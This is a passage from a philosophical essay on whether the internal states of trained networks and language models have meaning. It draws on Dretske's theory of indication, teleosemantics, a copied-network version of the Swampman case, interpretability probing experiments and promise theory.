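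That function is often unclear. If a visitor shines a torch at a wall, the charger robot will drive into the wall. Its light unit has misrepresented the wall if its function is to indicate the charger, but has worked perfectly if its function is only to indicate light. Dretske's own example was a kind of ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where it can survive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it up to its death. Biologists could describe the magnets in this case either as wrongly indicating low oxygen or as correctly indicating the direction of the magnetic field.

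Dretske suggested in 1986 that what a creature's internal state is about is definite only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A robot might learn to find its charger by a hum or a smell as well as by the lamp. Its internal state would then be for detecting the charger rather than any fixed list of lights, hums and smells. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so there is a complete list after all. The objection is stronger for a trained network, because engineers often freeze its weights, and so complete its list, before it starts work.

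The strict definition of indication is also hard for language models to meet. It requires a state to guarantee that something in the world is true, and few of their states could do so because the models learn from text that contains mistakes, jokes and lies. A looser definition, which requires a state only to make something more probable, would fit them better, but Dretske argued against loosening it.

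### Training as a kind of selection

Dretske's later theory belongs to a family called *teleosemantics*, which explains content in terms of biological functions. On the most common account, a part's function is what evolution selected it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a function. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why doctors can say something is wrong with it.

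Training could take the place of evolution. The charger robot kept the connection from its light unit because it helped the robot reach the charger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau also based functions on learning, and Justin Garson proposed that keeping some connections and losing others could count as selection even if nothing reproduces. Garson had brains in mind, but his proposal seems to cover artificial networks too.

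However, something can persist because of its own effects without having a function. A man who grips an electrified pole may be unable to let go because of the current. His grip persists because it lets the current flow, but nobody would call that its function. Larry Wright's original definition implied that it was one, and he later required the effect to be beneficial. Applying this requirement to a trained network means explaining what counts as a benefit. Reaching the charger may be good for a robot that stops without power, but it is harder to identify anything good for a network that only classifies photographs.

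In Ruth Millikan's version, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. The charger robot's light unit controls its wheels, and in training their movement succeeded because the charger was ahead. The light mattered only as a sign of the charger. This is a reason to think that the unit represents the charger, and misrepresents when the torch activates it. An account based only on what the unit detects would more naturally say that it represents light. The robot's weights and history are the same on both accounts, so even if we know everything about a network's training, we may not know what its states mean until we choose between theories.

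### A copied network

If content depends on history, two identical machines could differ in what their states are about. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says such theories are controversial partly because they make an organism's past affect the content of its present thoughts. The usual example is *Swampman*, a creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a living person. Dretske held that Swampman has no beliefs because his states, like perfect counterfeit money, have the wrong origin. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opposing intuition, that a creature with our eyes, hands and reactions must have states with content.

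Engineers could copy the charger robot's weights, 0.6 and 0, into a new robot that has never had a trial. A faulty program could also fill a third robot's memory with random numbers that happen to match those weights. If each number is equally likely to be any of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, both will match once in 121 attempts on average. All three robots would then do the same thing in every situation, as long as their weights stay fixed.

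The random robot is the true counterpart of Swampman, because its wiring has nothing to do with what its light unit indicates. The copy's weight, by contrast, is 0.6 because the original's was, and the original's weight rose during training because the unit was on when the charger was ahead. Similarly, a person's heart has a function because it descends from hearts that were selected for pumping, even though it was not itself selected. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg trace functions through lineages whose members are linked by inheritance. If copying a file counts as inheritance, the copied network can inherit content as well.

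Teleosemantics is probably useful for understanding language models only if a copy of a trained model can inherit the original's content. Developers train a model once and then run copies of its weights on many machines. If those copies could not inherit content, hardly any model in use would have any, however it was trained.

The random robot remains awkward for these theories. Suppose the engineers switch its learning on. Each time the light leads it to the charger, the weight from the light unit rises, and after some weeks the unit controls the wheels partly because of what it indicates. On a history-based theory, the unit would now represent something it didn't represent before, even though the robot drove to its charger in the same way throughout. Defenders can answer that a theory of content need not agree with every intuition, especially about cases that almost never occur. A random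 copy of a network with billions of weights is so unlikely that nobody will ever meet one.

### What researchers find inside language models

Researchers can test whether a trained network contains anything like a representation. The simplest method uses a *probe*, a formula for predicting some fact from the network's internal activity. For example, researchers might give a model the names of many towns, record the activity of its units, and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that matches each town's latitude. If the formula also works on towns they left out, the activity carries information about latitude.

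Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this with the Llama 2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Their data covered places in the world, the United States and New York City, as well as historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The information about place and time survived rewording of the prompts, and it had the same form for different kinds of thing, such as cities and landmarks. Some individual units tracked position or date. Gurnee and Tegmark cautiously concluded that the models had the basic ingredients of a world model. List cites their results as evidence for the kind of representation agents need.

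A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change that state, as in Verschure's proposed tests.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their best probes, which decoded the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered that activity so that a probe would decode a different position, the network generally predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

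In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity associated with Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that, at least for this prompt, the model got from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step about Texas. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

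In Dretske's terms, these interventions identify triggering causes. They show that a state affects the answer, but not that training connected the state to the answer because of what it indicated. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could help test this. If the activity began to track Texas before its connections to the answer formed, and those connections formed only in models where it tracked Texas, it would be much easier to defend the claim that what the state indicated was a structuring cause.

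The experiments also don't show whether the state is about Texas or only about the word "Texas" and the words that tend to occur near it, which is the same problem that arose with the bacterium. A language model trained to predict text succeeds when it gets the next word right, whether or not the text is true, whereas the charger robot succeeds only if it reaches an actual charger. The case that a model's states are about things outside text would be stronger if the model had also learned by operating a robot, or by running programs and checking their results.

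### Whether such states are beliefs

A state could represent something without being a belief. A person can imagine that it is snowing without believing it, and a language model that writes a story has to represent events that never happened. List also mentions that a model may give different answers to different users, or to different wordings of the same question, which suggests that it has no settled opinion.

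In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2025) examined two earlier methods of finding out from a model's internal activity whether it takes a sentence to be true. Both failed to generalise in basic ways; for instance, probes that worked on simple statements did badly on statements containing "not". A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may pick up something other than truth, such as how often people write such sentences. Frequency goes with truth in these examples, but not necessarily in "Paris is not in Japan".

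Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict words cannot have beliefs, because it isn't trained to represent the truth. But evolution did not select for truth itself either, and people still form accurate beliefs because they are useful for playing a board game, investing money or getting from Prague to Toronto. Accurate internal states might be just as useful for predicting the next word.

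Their comparison refutes the claim that word prediction cannot produce beliefs. It doesn't show that prediction has produced any, because a model might predict well by using many separate shortcuts. The Dallas experiment is some evidence against shortcuts in one case. A state that affected many different tasks in the right way would be stronger evidence. If changing what a model represented about a closed road altered its directions, its estimate of the arrival time and its advice about where to buy petrol, it would be much more natural to call that state a belief.

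### Goals that come from someone else

Another argument against meaning in machines is that things have meaning only for a being with goals, and only living things originate goals. A machine pursues goals that people gave it. It may work out sub-goals that nobody mentioned, but on this view they mean nothing to the machine because they only serve the human goals. For example, the delivery robot may form the sub-goal of finding a ramp, but only because the hospital wants blood samples at the laboratory.

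The argument that a robot's sub-goals are meaningless because humans set its goals is weak by itself. If a father sends his daughter to buy bread and the baker is closed, she may decide to look for a supermarket. Her father set the goal, but her thought is still about a supermarket. A defender would answer that the girl already has goals of her own, such as pleasing her father or having lunch, and that she adopted his goal because of them. That is a fair reply, but it changes the argument. The objection becomes that the robot has no goals of its own to connect the given goals with, rather than that somebody else set them.

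This stronger version relies on two senses of "meaning", mattering to someone and being about something. A bored clerk may not care about the pension forms she processes, but she still knows what they are about. Similarly, a robot might care about nothing and still have a state that represented a ramp. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that a system can't represent anything unless something matters to it. Someone who thinks that all content depends on what is good for an organism may accept that premise, which would support Farnsworth's demand for a self-maintaining agent.

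Teleosemantics gives the argument a better basis. A theory of original intentionality can't explain content by functions that come from somebody's intentions. A computer's trackpad, for example, has only a derived function, because its designers intended it to move the cursor. Functions that come from evolution avoid this problem, since evolution has no intentions. But engineers chose to reward the charger robot for reaching its charger, so the content of its light unit may be derived too.

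However, the engineers' choice does not determine which unit takes control of the wheels. Suppose they had mixed up two cables and believed that the fan unit detected light. Training would still have strengthened the connection from the real light unit, because only that unit was reliably on when the charger was ahead. A label in a manual means whatever its authors and readers take it to mean, but the engineers could be wrong about what this unit represents. So even if the unit's function depends partly on their intentions, its content does not come simply from their interpretation.

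### Intentionality as selection in promise theory

Some engineers use "intentionality" for something much simpler. *Promise theory* describes systems made of independent parts, called agents, which can be people, programs or molecules. Each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) defines intentionality as an agent's ability to select from alternative next steps and so direct an internal process towards an outcome "in some semantic representation". Intent is the selection of one course of action whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. An automatic gearbox selects from several gears, and Burgess treats a person's choices as a far more complex case of selection.

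A deterministic system can meet this definition, and Burgess accepts that the process of selection may be deterministic. He also argues that autonomous agents will look nondeterministic to one another. To follow a signal completely, a receiver has to sample it at more than twice its highest frequency, and agents of similar speed can't all sample one another that often, so they will miss part of the input, like users of a busy server who can't see one another's requests.

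The definition is useful for designing systems that have to cooperate, but it is closer to intending than to aboutness. A gearbox, for example, can select third gear whether or not any of its states is about the car's speed. The definition also relies on the phrase "semantic representation", which presupposes the aboutness that Searle and Dretske were trying to explain, so it doesn't compete with either of their accounts.

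Burgess grants that the intent of a simple machine is a proxy for some human's intent, but he finds it cumbersome to say so. He points out that a door handle still promises to open the door long after its inventor has died. This shows that a purpose can outlast the person who gave it, but not that the handle has a purpose of its own. Similarly, an inscription in a language nobody can read any more may still be about a king's victories because the people who carved it meant it to be.
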